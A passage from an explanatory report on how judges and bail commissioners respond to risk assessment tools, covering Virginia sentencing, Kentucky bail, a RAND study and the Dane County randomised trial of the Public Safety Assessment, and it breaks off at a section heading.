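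### How Virginia's checkbox changed sentences

Virginia introduced its tool for nonviolent offenders statewide on 1 July 2002. The commission had built it from a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to predict who would be convicted of another felony within three years. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommended jail or prison. The version that courts used until 2013 counted employment and marital status as well as age and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added nine.

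The commission's records contain no risk scores for people sentenced before the tool was introduced, so Stevenson and Doleac couldn't check how judges had sentenced people it would have rated low-risk. They compared offenders whose scores fell just below or just above the cut-off. Only those below it got a tick in the box recommending an alternative punishment. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a sudden difference between their sentences must come from the tick.

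This comparison would fail if officials adjusted scores to get particular defendants under the cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this, since age, sex, race, offence, criminal record and guidelines sentence did not jump at the cut-off. But people just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) put the difference in sentence length at about 1.75 months in the *Online Appendix* to the journal article, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

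The tick affected some sentences, but judges still overrode most of the recommendations. They gave an alternative to 44% of the people the tool recommended for one, an override rate of 56%. Most of that 44% would probably have got an alternative anyway, because the tick kept only about six more people in every hundred near the cut-off out of custody. The two figures aren't directly comparable. Someone who was facing prison and got a short jail term counts as diverted but still goes into custody, and the 44% covers everyone with a recommendation, including people far from the cut-off.

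Judges also gave alternatives to jail or prison to 16% of the people the tool had not recommended for them, so they sometimes departed from its advice in the lenient direction. Virginia's official reports omit this figure. The tool never recommended incarceration, but the sentencing guidelines already recommended jail or prison for everyone it assessed, and that recommendation stood when the tool did not recommend an alternative.

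Leaving the box empty also affected sentences. To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed for eligible offenders and for offenders the tool didn't cover. For instance, if the share going to jail or prison had fallen by four percentage points in the first group and three in the second, they would have attributed one point to the tool. They found no net change in the chance of incarceration or the length of sentences. Since people with a tick got lighter sentences because of it, people without one must have got heavier sentences than before. Virginia had adopted the tool to keep people out of prison, but judges shifted prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones.

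An override rate doesn't measure how risk scores affect offenders who aren't recommended for an alternative to jail. Suppose a judge used to jail 80 of every 100 eligible offenders, whatever their risk. She now jails 75 of every 100 who are recommended for an alternative and 85 of every 100 who aren't. Her override rate is 75%, but that figure excludes the additional five in every 100 whom she jails because they had no recommendation.

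Sex offenders were scored with a separate tool, which could only raise the top of the recommended range. People who scored just above its first cut-off got sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. Yet after the tool was introduced, people convicted of rape became about 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24% overall. Judges evidently became more lenient toward low scorers, and this outweighed their added severity toward high scorers.

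Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges used low scores as political cover. Several judges told them that a judge faces much worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have. They mention Aaron Persky, who gave a Stanford student six months in jail for sexual assault in 2016 and lost his job in a recall campaign. A low score would have given him a second opinion to cite. This explanation is a hypothesis, but if it is right, the tool changed sentences without judges deferring to it, because they already favored lighter sentences and used the scores to defend them.

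Virginia's General Assembly reappoints judges every eight years, and since 2009 it has formally considered how closely they comply with the sentencing guidelines. A judge who refuses the alternative to incarceration that the risk tool recommends for a nonviolent offender can still count as complying, so judges had much less reason to worry about overriding the tool than about departing from the guidelines.

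### Whom the departures helped

A judge might override a recommendation because she knows something about the defendant's risk that the score leaves out, because she distrusts the score for some groups of people, or because she cares about something other than risk. Stevenson and Doleac tried to distinguish these reasons by testing which characteristics predicted an alternative sentence among people with the same score and the same guidelines sentence.

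Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to get an alternative, whether or not the tool recommended one. That difference is large for people without a recommendation, because judges diverted only 16% of them on average. Women and unemployed people were also more likely to get an alternative than their scores implied. Black defendants without a recommendation were about 3 percentage points less likely to get an alternative than comparable white defendants. Among people the tool did recommend, the racial difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

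In their later analysis, Stevenson and Doleac looked at sentence length instead. The table converts their results into percentages. The middle column compares people with the same risk score, and the last column also holds constant the guidelines sentence, the judge and a second risk score that the researchers built.

| Virginia, fiscal 2003–2004 | Same risk score | Also same guidelines sentence, judge and second risk score |
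|---|---|---|
| Black | 27% longer | 13% longer |
| Under 23 | 25% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Women | 17% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 4% shorter (could be chance) | 7% shorter |

About half the racial gap disappears in the last column, mostly because the guidelines recommended longer sentences for Black defendants. The remaining 13% gap is between defendants who had the same judge, risk score and recommended sentence. Details missing from the records, such as how serious the offence was compared with others of its type, might explain some of it. The age gap hardly shrinks, which suggests that judges were deliberately lenient towards young defendants.

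The pattern for unemployed people has a similar explanation. The tool raised their risk scores for being unemployed, and judges partly offset the increase. A judge may think that a man who stole because he had no work is less to blame than his score suggests, even if she agrees that he is more likely to steal again.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges had better information about risk by checking whether the people judges diverted had lower scores on the researchers' own model, a machine learning model with many more inputs than Virginia's tool. They found no relationship. This counts against the idea that judges override a tool because they can see who is dangerous, but the test is weak. The model used the same sort of recorded facts as the tool, so it didn't include anything a judge learned from a defendant's conduct in court. It was also barely more accurate, with a reported AUC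 of 0.591 compared with 0.579 for the tool. Judges could have been spotting real differences in risk that neither score captured.

The tool gave Black defendants higher scores on average, even though race was not an input. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black defendants with the same guidelines sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap in scores. Stevenson and Doleac detected no statewide change in racial disparities in sentencing, although following such a tool could be expected to widen them. Judges had already been giving Black defendants heavier sentences. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

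The result was different among judges who responded most to the tick, whom Stevenson and Doleac identified by how much their sentences jumped at the cut-off. In those courts, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. Part of the rise came from the scores, and the rest came from judges being more willing to make an exception for a white defendant with a high score than for a Black one. A single override rate for the court would conceal both this disparity and these judges' heavier use of the tool. Stevenson and Doleac treat the finding as a warning sign rather than a general rule, since their measure of responsiveness is noisy and the judges may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

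### If judges had never overridden the tool

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always complied. In the simulation, everyone with a tick got a sentence without custody. Everyone else got a predicted sentence based only on the risk score and the guidelines, so two people with the same numbers always got the same sentence. The table compares the simulation with what judges did. The range for all eligible offenders comes from versions of the simulation that Stevenson and Doleac added later.

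| Virginia, nonviolent offenders | Change after the tool arrived | Simulated change with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison, all eligible offenders | None detected | 7 to 19 points lower |
| Chance of jail or prison, under 23 relative to older | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Sentence length, under 23 relative to older | 12% longer | 45% to 53% longer |
| Chance of jail or prison, Black relative to white | None detected | 3.7 points higher |

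The fall is 19 points if everyone with a tick avoids custody entirely, and 7 points if those of them who were facing prison get a year in jail instead, which Virginia also counts as an alternative. Both estimates leave the sentences of people without a tick unchanged. The working paper gives two figures for the increase in young people's sentences, 53% in its introduction and about 45% in its results section. The racial gap is the least certain result because it shrinks, and could be due to chance, if prison-bound offenders with a tick get a short jail term.

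Virginia's judges kept many people in custody whom the tool recommended for diversion, and they diverted many young people whom it did not recommend. Whether these overrides did more good than harm depends on how much a 20-year-old's youth should count.

Stevenson and Doleac declined to estimate the simulation's effect on crime, because they would have had to guess what people in prison would have done if judges had released them. The simulation assumes that prosecutors and defence lawyers would strike the same plea bargains if the score fixed the sentence, which seems unlikely when they could see the score while they negotiated.

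### How the influence faded

The tick had its strongest effect in the tool's first two years. Stevenson and Doleac repeated their comparison at the cut-off for each two-year period and found that the jump in sentences had already shrunk by fiscal years 2004 and 2005. In most later periods, they couldn't distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk people who got an alternative gradually fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

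The comparison at the cut-off shows a much bigger change than the override rate does. The override rate rose from a little over 50% to a little over 60%, which on its own might suggest that judges had become only slightly more sceptical. But judges were still counted as following more than a third of the recommendations when the recommendation made little or no detectable difference to people near the cut-off. In most of those cases, the judge would probably have made the same decision without the recommendation. The commission's more recent override rates, near 50%, come from a revised version of the tool, so they don't show that judges have regained interest in it.

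Stevenson and Doleac suggest that training sessions and novelty may have drawn attention to the tool at first, or that judges tried it and didn't find it useful. The second explanation is easy to believe, given the tool's AUC of only 0.579. They think the figure is low partly because the tool compares only people convicted of similar low-level offences, which leaves few easy cases. But judges were supposed to use the tool for these low-level offences, and they already had most of the same facts in the file.

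Judges with automation bias would be expected to show the opposite pattern, relying on the tool more as they got used to it. The Virginia results are evidence against this for experienced judges using a weak, voluntary tool. They don't show how the same judges would respond to a more accurate system or one that gave a full set of reasons.

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool seems to have had even less influence. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, reports that the state sentencing commission's early analysis of its data found no effect on sentences. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment has so far had "at most modest effects" on American pretrial and sentencing decisions. They reviewed studies from 2010 to 2025 but did not pool the results into a single estimate. They acknowledge that their search was not exhaustive, so they may have missed studies with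 contrary findings.

### Bail in Kentucky

The remaining evidence is mostly about bail, where judges are supposed to consider fewer aims than at sentencing. Kentucky is the best-known example because a 2011 law required officials to assess defendants' risk and made release without money bail the default for those rated low or moderate risk.

Judges released 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants before risk assessment became mandatory, according to a 2018 policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac. If judges had followed every recommendation, that figure would have risen to 100%. It rose to 67%, about a ninth of the potential increase.

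The override rate in Kentucky was higher than the release figures suggest, because many of the people whom judges released had to pay bail. If any release counts as agreement with the default, the override rate was about 33%. But the default was release without money bail, which the median judge granted to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, for an override rate of about 63%. The second rate is the relevant one for defendants who can't raise the money, since setting bail has the same result for them as ordering detention.

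Pruss writes that the tool ultimately did not increase the number of releases overall. Her account is compatible with the four-point rise if the rise was temporary, or if judges also released fewer high-risk defendants. Both patterns appeared in Virginia, where the tool's influence faded and people without a low-risk rating got heavier sentences.

Kentucky's judges also overrode the tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, according to Pruss, and racial disparities in release grew as a result. Disparities can therefore grow even when a tool gives two people the same lenient recommendation, because judges may follow it for only one of them.

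Stevenson and Doleac give a somewhat different explanation. They cite work by Stevenson and by Albright that found wider racial disparities after courts began using risk assessment, which they attribute largely to courts in some regions adopting the tool's advice more readily than others. An invented example shows how this could happen without any judge treating defendants differently by race. Two counties each have 100 low-risk defendants. In the first, 90 are white and 10 are Black, and judges follow 60% of the recommendations to release. In the second, 50 are white and 50 are Black, and judges follow 20%.

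| Invented example | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| First county | 54 of 90 | 6 of 10 |
| Second county | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Both counties | 64 of 140 (46%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

Judges within each county release Black and white defendants at the same rate, but across the two counties white defendants are much more likely to go free. Kentucky's gap could come from where defendants live, from individual judges who are harsher towards Black defendants, or from both. Each cause calls for a different remedy. If individual judges are harsher, a chief judge could review their overrides. If the gap comes from where people live, reviewing each judge's decisions would reveal no bias, and the state would have to persuade the second county's judges to use the tool.

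### Bail judges who follow the advice more often

The clearest evidence of how much a defendant's release depends on the judge comes from a study by the research organization RAND, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024). When a pretrial tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

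The judges who departed from the tool's advice often gave more weight than it did to a defendant's criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. The tool may already have counted the record, in which case these judges were counting it twice. Giving extra weight to the charge is easier to defend, because even if two defendants are equally likely to be arrested again, a judge may worry more about releasing the one accused of a violent crime. A judge's age, previous occupation and area also helped predict how often she followed the tool, but the characteristics researchers could observe left about half of the variation between judges unexplained.

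Anwar and colleagues also found that racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often. They conclude that disparities would fall if the judges who follow the recommendations least followed them more. This appears to contradict the Virginia finding that disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

The two studies may differ partly because they measured different things. Stevenson and Doleac looked for judges whose sentences changed at the cut-off, so a judge who ignored the tick would not count as responsive, however lenient she was. Anwar and colleagues grouped judges by how often their decisions matched a recommendation to release, so a lenient judge who never looked at the tool would often match it and count as a follower. Anwar and colleagues' results may therefore reflect the difference between lenient and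 strict judges more than the difference between judges who take advice and those who don't.

The disparity can also shrink for an arithmetical reason. Suppose a tool recommends release for equal numbers of Black and white defendants. If a judge follows 95% of those recommendations, the racial gap in release rates among these defendants can't exceed 10 percentage points. Even if every override falls on Black defendants, she still releases 90% of the Black defendants and 100% of the white defendants. A judge who follows 50% could in principle release every white defendant and no Black ones. Following the advice more often leaves less room for unequal treatment, at least among people recommended for release, which benefits those defendants even if the judge remains just as biased.

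Defendants whom the tool doesn't recommend for leniency gain nothing when judges follow its recommendations. If the tool gives Black defendants higher risk scores, as Virginia's did, fewer of them are recommended for leniency, and even perfect compliance by judges would not close that gap.

### Whether overrides lead to better decisions

It is easier to establish how often judges override a tool, and whom they favor when they do, than whether they are right to override it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found limited evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions. Overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe how the people judges detain would have behaved if released.

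Researchers can get around this problem where courts assign cases to judges at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Kleinberg and colleagues and Angelova and colleagues among the economists who have developed methods for doing so. In an invented example, two judges each get 1,000 randomly assigned defendants, and the tool recommends releasing 800 of each judge's defendants. The first judge releases all 800, and 120 of them get into trouble. The second judge overrides the tool for 100 of the 800 and releases the other 700.

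Cases were assigned to the judges at random, so about 120 of the second judge's 800 people would also have gotten into trouble if she had released them all. If 90 of the 700 she released get into trouble, the 100 she detained would have accounted for about 30. Her overrides would then contain real information, because she picked out people with a 30% risk from a group with an average risk of 15%. If 105 of the 700 get into trouble, the 100 she detained would have accounted for only about 15, the number expected if she had chosen them at random.

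Real courts rarely have a judge who releases everyone the tool recommends releasing, so researchers estimate the outcomes such a judge would see by extrapolating from more and less lenient judges. Even when the people the second judge detained were twice as risky as average, 70 of the 100 would have caused no trouble. The hardest question is whether detaining those 70 is acceptable, and statistical methods cannot answer it.

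The RAND figures suggest that many harsh overrides led to detention with no detectable benefit to public safety. Judges who followed the advice at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed it at a low rate, yet Anwar and colleagues found no difference in reoffending between the defendants assigned to the two groups. This interpretation depends on the two groups of judges having had similar defendants. Area helped predict how often a judge followed the tool, so if the lenient judges worked in places with less crime, equal reoffending rates could hide additional reoffending caused by releasing more people. Comparing judges in the same court would be more convincing than comparing judges across a whole state.

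Kleinberg and colleagues made the strongest case for fewer overrides in their study of New York bail. According to Stevenson and Doleac, their simulation suggested that letting a machine learning algorithm decide whom to detain could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population, and could also reduce racial disparities. The gain would come from jailing some high-risk defendants whom judges now release and releasing an equal number of low-risk defendants whom judges now jail.

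Stevenson and Doleac are sceptical that any court would see gains on that scale. The simulation counts releasing a high-risk teenager as a mistake, but a better prediction won't change the decision of a judge who is unwilling to jail someone so young. Virginia's results give this objection some support, because reoffending didn't fall even among people sentenced by the judges who responded most to the tool, and those judges were also lenient towards the young. But Virginia's tool was a checklist that ranked people only a little better than chance, so its failure there doesn't show that a more accurate model would fail in New York.

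The working paper found that, across Virginia, the share of eligible offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point after the tool was introduced. In the later analysis by Stevenson and Doleac, the increase was about 0.8 points and could have been chance. Neither version shows any sign of the fall in crime that supporters expected from moving prison time to people with higher scores.

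Prison seemed to prevent some crime among people near the cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac found that people who just missed a recommendation for an alternative sentence were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than those who just got one. A judge who refused an alternative to someone near the cut-off may therefore have prevented an offence, but such refusals also locked up people who would not have reoffended. The estimate looks too large to take literally, because only about 6 more people in every 100 went into custody on the harsher side of the cut-off. Longer sentences for others on that side might explain part of the difference. The difference in new convictions, as opposed to charges, could have been due to chance.

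Raw comparisons of reoffending are more likely to mislead. Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, about a study led by Yi-Jen Ho, reports that about 14% of offenders reoffended when the tool recommended an alternative punishment and the judge agreed. The rate was 25.71% when the judge jailed the offender despite that recommendation. Ho concludes that the tool helps identify people who can safely receive alternatives, and the release says that following the tool's advice made offenders less likely to return to jail.

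Among offenders the tool rated "low-risk," 25.71% of those jailed reoffended, compared with 14% of those given an alternative. This gap could reflect the judges' skill at overriding the tool. If a judge can tell which "low-risk" offenders are actually dangerous and jails only them, the people she jails will reoffend more often after release than the rest. The gap could also mean that jail made people more likely to reoffend because they lost their jobs or homes, in which case the overrides did harm. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare people with the same prospects, some jailed and some not. Such a comparison is hard to find because careful judges base the decision to jail someone on those prospects.

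## The randomised trial of risk scores in a Wisconsin court

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, chance determined which bail hearings came with a risk score. Researchers could therefore observe how judges decided without a score, which studies of existing court records have to estimate. Imai and colleagues believe this was the first randomised trial in a real court of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

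The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the risk score tested in the trial, changed few decisions. Defendants whose judges received a score missed court and committed new crimes at about the same rates as defendants whose judges did not.

### How the trial worked

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial with the county from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The lab randomised cases rather than judges, so the same officials decided some cases with the PSA and others without it. Staff scored every defendant but included a printout of the score only in even-numbered cases. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and nobody else knew which was next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a defendant into either group.

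The officials were court commissioners, whom the research papers call judges. They saw defendants shortly after arrest, if the defendants were still in jail. People arrested for misdemeanours could pay a standard amount and leave before the hearing, so the trial doesn't cover many of the easiest cases (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*).

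The printout scored the defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and included a warning flag for violent crime. It also listed the defendant's age and criminal record and recommended a type of bail. The PSA itself produces only the scores. The recommendation comes from a separate local formula, the Decision Making Framework, which combines the scores with the county's own policies. Without the printout, commissioners still had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers about the defendant's record, job and family.

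Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the lawyers also received the printout. The trial therefore measured the effect of bringing a score into the courtroom, not just its effect on how the commissioner read the file. A prosecutor might have pointed to a high score, or a defence lawyer to a low one. A commissioner persuaded by that argument would have moved towards the recommendation without deferring to the tool.

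The main choice was between a signature bond and cash bail. A defendant given a signature bond promises to return to court and pays nothing. A defendant given cash bail must deposit a set amount to be released, and Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to put up the money. Cash bail does not always lead to detention, because some defendants pay it. Others stay in jail despite a signature bond because immigration officials or another authority want them held.

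The lab followed defendants for two years, but the most detailed published results come from an earlier stage. Imai and colleagues analysed the first 12 months of cases with a year of follow-up, keeping only each person's first hearing, which left 1,891 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the same data, which they describe as about 40% of the trial's cases. Danser and colleagues cover all 30 months of cases.

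### How often decisions matched the recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared each bail decision with the PSA's recommendation, including in the cases where the commissioner never saw it.

| Dane County, first-year cases | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and decision both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Recommendation and decision both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
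| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail set | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The difference is 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 9.5 points. The printout almost certainly had some effect, but even at the top of that range it accounts for only about one match in eight.

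When commissioners had the printout, they overrode its recommendation in 24.5% of cases. Publishing that figure alone would not prove that commissioners think for themselves, because a commissioner who threw away every printout unread and decided cases as before would have "overridden" about 30% of the recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the judge goes against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, but that figure comes from the group without the printout. It measures how far the commissioners' usual decisions differed from the formula, since they had no recommendation to reject.

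The unaided agreement rate of 70% is also only about 13 percentage points higher than chance would produce. Both the commissioners and the PSA favoured signature bonds, so about 57% of their choices would have matched even if they had been unrelated.

The commissioners' decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations more often when it recommended cash bail. When it recommended a signature bond, they set cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. When it recommended cash bail, they gave a signature bond in 57% of cases without the printout and 48% with it. The 48% figure suggests that commissioners who saw the printout did not automatically follow it, but their decisions could reflect long-standing leniency as easily as careful scrutiny of each printout.

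These two shifts nearly cancelled out. Commissioners set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the printout and 25.6% with it. The printout changed who had to pay more than how many did, so Imai and colleagues could report little overall effect on decisions even though agreement rose.

The full 30 months of data show a larger effect on some high-risk defendants. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, Danser and colleagues found that 58% got a signature bond without the printout and 45% with it. Most of that shift was to bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30% of cases. Danser and colleagues call the changes modest, but $500 can keep a poor defendant in jail.

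An agreement rate also doesn't capture changes in the amount of bail. If the printout leads a commissioner to set bail at $500 instead of $2,000, the decision still counts as cash bail. Greiner and colleagues found in the first year's data that bail types and amounts varied less when commissioners had the printout, an effect they describe as strong. Consistency was one of the main reasons for adopting such tools, so the PSA may have partly worked. However, more uniform bail isn't necessarily better if the score behind it predicts risk poorly.

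The 5.6-point difference may understate the tool's influence if commissioners also followed its pattern of recommendations in cases without a printout. They could have started doing so before the trial, because the county had already been giving them the PSA for about a month. Imai and colleagues checked whether decisions on one hearing day depended on how many printouts commissioners had received on the previous one. They found no sign of this, but the test could reliably detect only large effects, such as one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by 2.7. It also wasn't designed to detect a habit that formed slowly over months.

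### Differences by sex, race and age

The PSA doesn't use sex or race, but commissioners might still respond to it differently depending on the defendant's sex or race. Imai and colleagues' counts give the percentage of each group that received a signature bond.

| Share given a signature bond | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| White men | 75.9% | 73.4% |
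| Non-white men | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Aged 22 or under | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| Aged 46 or over | 72.9% | 80.6% |

The gap between women and men grew from about 5 points to 12. In this simple comparison, the increase could be due to chance, because only 400 of the defendants were women. Imai and colleagues also compared men and women with the same estimated risk and again found a wider gap with the printout. It was statistically significant when they measured risk by violent crime. The printout seemed to make commissioners more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and harsher towards men who were more likely to commit a violent crime. If so, it helped commissioners distinguish higher-risk men from lower-risk men, but did not help them do the same for women.

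Race made little difference to the printout's effect. White men were somewhat more likely than non-white men to get a signature bond both with and without the printout, and the gap was slightly smaller with it. Danser and colleagues also found no significant change in racial fairness over the full trial. In Virginia, by contrast, the racial gap in sentences widened among the judges who responded most to the tool.

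Virginia's tool also made judges harsher towards young offenders relative to older ones. In Dane County, the youngest defendants did slightly better with the printout, while those aged 29 to 35 did slightly worse. The Dane County differences are weak evidence, because Imai and colleagues examined five age groups and three kinds of misconduct, and with that many comparisons a few will look interesting by chance.

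### What happened to defendants afterwards

The first year's data show almost no difference in misconduct. These percentages also come from Imai and colleagues' counts.

| Within 12 months | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

For the first two rows, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points either way. The first-year results therefore rule out a 10-point fall in crime, but not a fall of 3 or 4 points, which would still be valuable to a county. The longer-term data make a benefit of that size look less likely. Over 30 months, Danser and colleagues found that 28% of defendants in the printout group and 27% in the other group had a new crime on record. They also found no significant change in missed court dates, violent crime or days in jail before trial.

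The rates are less certain than the comparison between the groups. Imai and colleagues reported missed court dates in 29% of cases, while Ben-Michael and colleagues reported them in 18% of the same number of cases, a big change for a slight update of the data. The comparison still holds if the corrections affected both groups equally.

Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lack of benefit, both of which they call guesses. One is that the PSA predicted badly in Dane County, since defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail itself hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that the type of bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, who would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, say, low cash bail.

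If the second explanation is right, even a perfect tool and a perfectly attentive commissioner could barely have reduced misconduct by changing bail decisions. They could still have spared people from paying bail, or from being jailed because they couldn't pay it, but time in jail did not fall either.

### The commissioner, the PSA, or both

To compare who decides best, Ben-Michael and colleagues define a mistake as either giving a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble or setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can count mistakes of the second kind, but the random split shows how much their number differed between the groups.

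In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, mistaken releases fell from 22.4% of cases without the printout to 21.3% with it. Signature bonds for people who stayed crime-free rose from 52.4% of cases to 53.1%, which implies that unnecessary cash bail fell by 0.7 points. Total mistakes fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error was around 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for defendants' characteristics, found no significant improvement for any of the three kinds of misconduct.

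Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond. If the printout had helped commissioners judge when to override it, more of the people they released against its advice should have stayed out of trouble than in similar cases without the printout. The researchers found no clear sign of this. With the printout, commissioners followed the advice a little more often, but apparently got no better at recognising when it was wrong.

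According to the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019), the county told defendants that they were in the study, and their lawyers received the printout at the same time as the commissioner. This could distort the comparison if defendants behaved differently because they had learned their scores, though it seems unlikely that many did.

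Comparing the commissioners with the PSA alone is harder, because the PSA never decided a case by itself. But staff calculated a recommendation every time, and the two can differ in their number of mistakes only where they disagree. Without the printout, they disagreed in two sets of cases:

- In 195 cases, the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond. The records show how these people behaved. Each one who stayed out of trouble is someone the PSA would have burdened with bail for nothing, and each one who didn't is a mistake it would have avoided.
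- In 89 cases, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the commissioner set cash bail. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond.

Suppose that 150 of the 195 stayed out of trouble and 45 did not (the split is invented). In those cases the PSA would have made 105 more mistakes than the commissioners. If all of the other 89 would have behaved well on a signature bond, the PSA would have made 89 fewer mistakes than the commissioners in their cases, and 16 more overall. If none of them would have, it would have made 194 more overall. With this split, then, the PSA makes more mistakes than the commissioners whatever the 89 would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range with data from the printout group, where commissioners gave signature bonds to more of the people the PSA would have released, so fewer outcomes are missing.

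Imai and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners imposed, particularly for non-white defendants, without clearly reducing mistaken releases. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while commissioners set it in 25%. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of defendants would have come to court whatever the commissioner decided, and that over 90% would have committed no violent crime.

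Some of that harshness comes from the Decision Making Framework rather than the risk scores. A county could make the framework more lenient without changing the PSA.

Whether the PSA is too harsh also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues find the commissioners better than the PSA alone even if a mistaken release is almost three times as bad as unnecessary cash bail. For missed court dates, the commissioners are clearly better only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. The researchers tried relative weights from 0.01 to 100 for the two mistakes and found none at which the data showed the PSA alone to be better.

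If anything, this scoring favours cash bail, because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have got into trouble on a signature bond, even if they also get into trouble with cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller definition of a good decision would depend on both outcomes. If cash bail changes the outcome for only about 5% of defendants, much of the bail counted as correct here did not prevent any trouble.

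Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the cases in which seeing the recommendation would improve commissioners' decisions. When they measured mistakes by new crimes, they found only extreme cases, where both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Showing the recommendation only in those cases would have prevented about one mistake per hundred cases, compared with never showing it.

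Finally, they gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the commissioners and would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is little evidence of what current ones would do. But any model given only those inputs would lack what the commissioners learned from the police account and the lawyers.

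### How far the result reaches

The trial had many defendants but may have involved very few decision-makers. Imai and colleagues write of "the judge" throughout, while Danser and colleagues refer to commissioners without saying how many there were. More cases would make the estimate for those officials more precise, but wouldn't show how other officials would respond. Judges in the RAND study of bail differed widely in how often they followed recommendations to release. A trial among judges whose decisions already tend to match the formula's recommendations, or who are new and unsure of themselves, could produce a very different number from 5.6.

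The PSA is also a simple checklist based mostly on criminal history, which commissioners could often learn from the file or the prosecutor. It predicted weakly in this county, so experienced officials had little reason to change their minds because of it. The trial is good evidence that giving a weak score to experienced people does little harm or good. The Dane County data can't show whether a more accurate tool would improve decisions, or whether a more persuasive one would draw more deference regardless of its accuracy.

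The result is an even weaker guide to sentencing, where judges weigh blame as well as risk and may have to choose a number of months. A similar trial of sentencing could measure just as well how often judges agree with a recommendation they haven't seen, but establishing which sentences were mistakes would be much harder.

Dane County Criminal Justice Council announced that commissioners would get the PSA for defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the trial's final report, and that it would review the Decision Making Framework that year. Once every case has a printout, the county no longer has a comparison group. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the scores as something commissioners may use but need not follow.

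The same lab has used the design in other courts. According to Access to Justice Lab's *A2J PSA RCT Update* (2018), a trial of the PSA was already running in Polk County, Iowa, and another was due to start in Linn County that summer. In January 2024, Danser and colleagues said they were investigating whether their two explanations held at their other trial sites, and promised Dane County the combined results.

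## Experiments outside court and interviews with judges

The Wisconsin trial compared commissioners' decisions with and without a printout, but it couldn't show what a commissioner thought before reading one, or why she didn't follow it. Experiments outside court can record people's predictions before and after they see advice. In interviews and surveys, judges can give their reasons, although they may not know what influenced them, or may not want to say.

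### Predictions with and without advice

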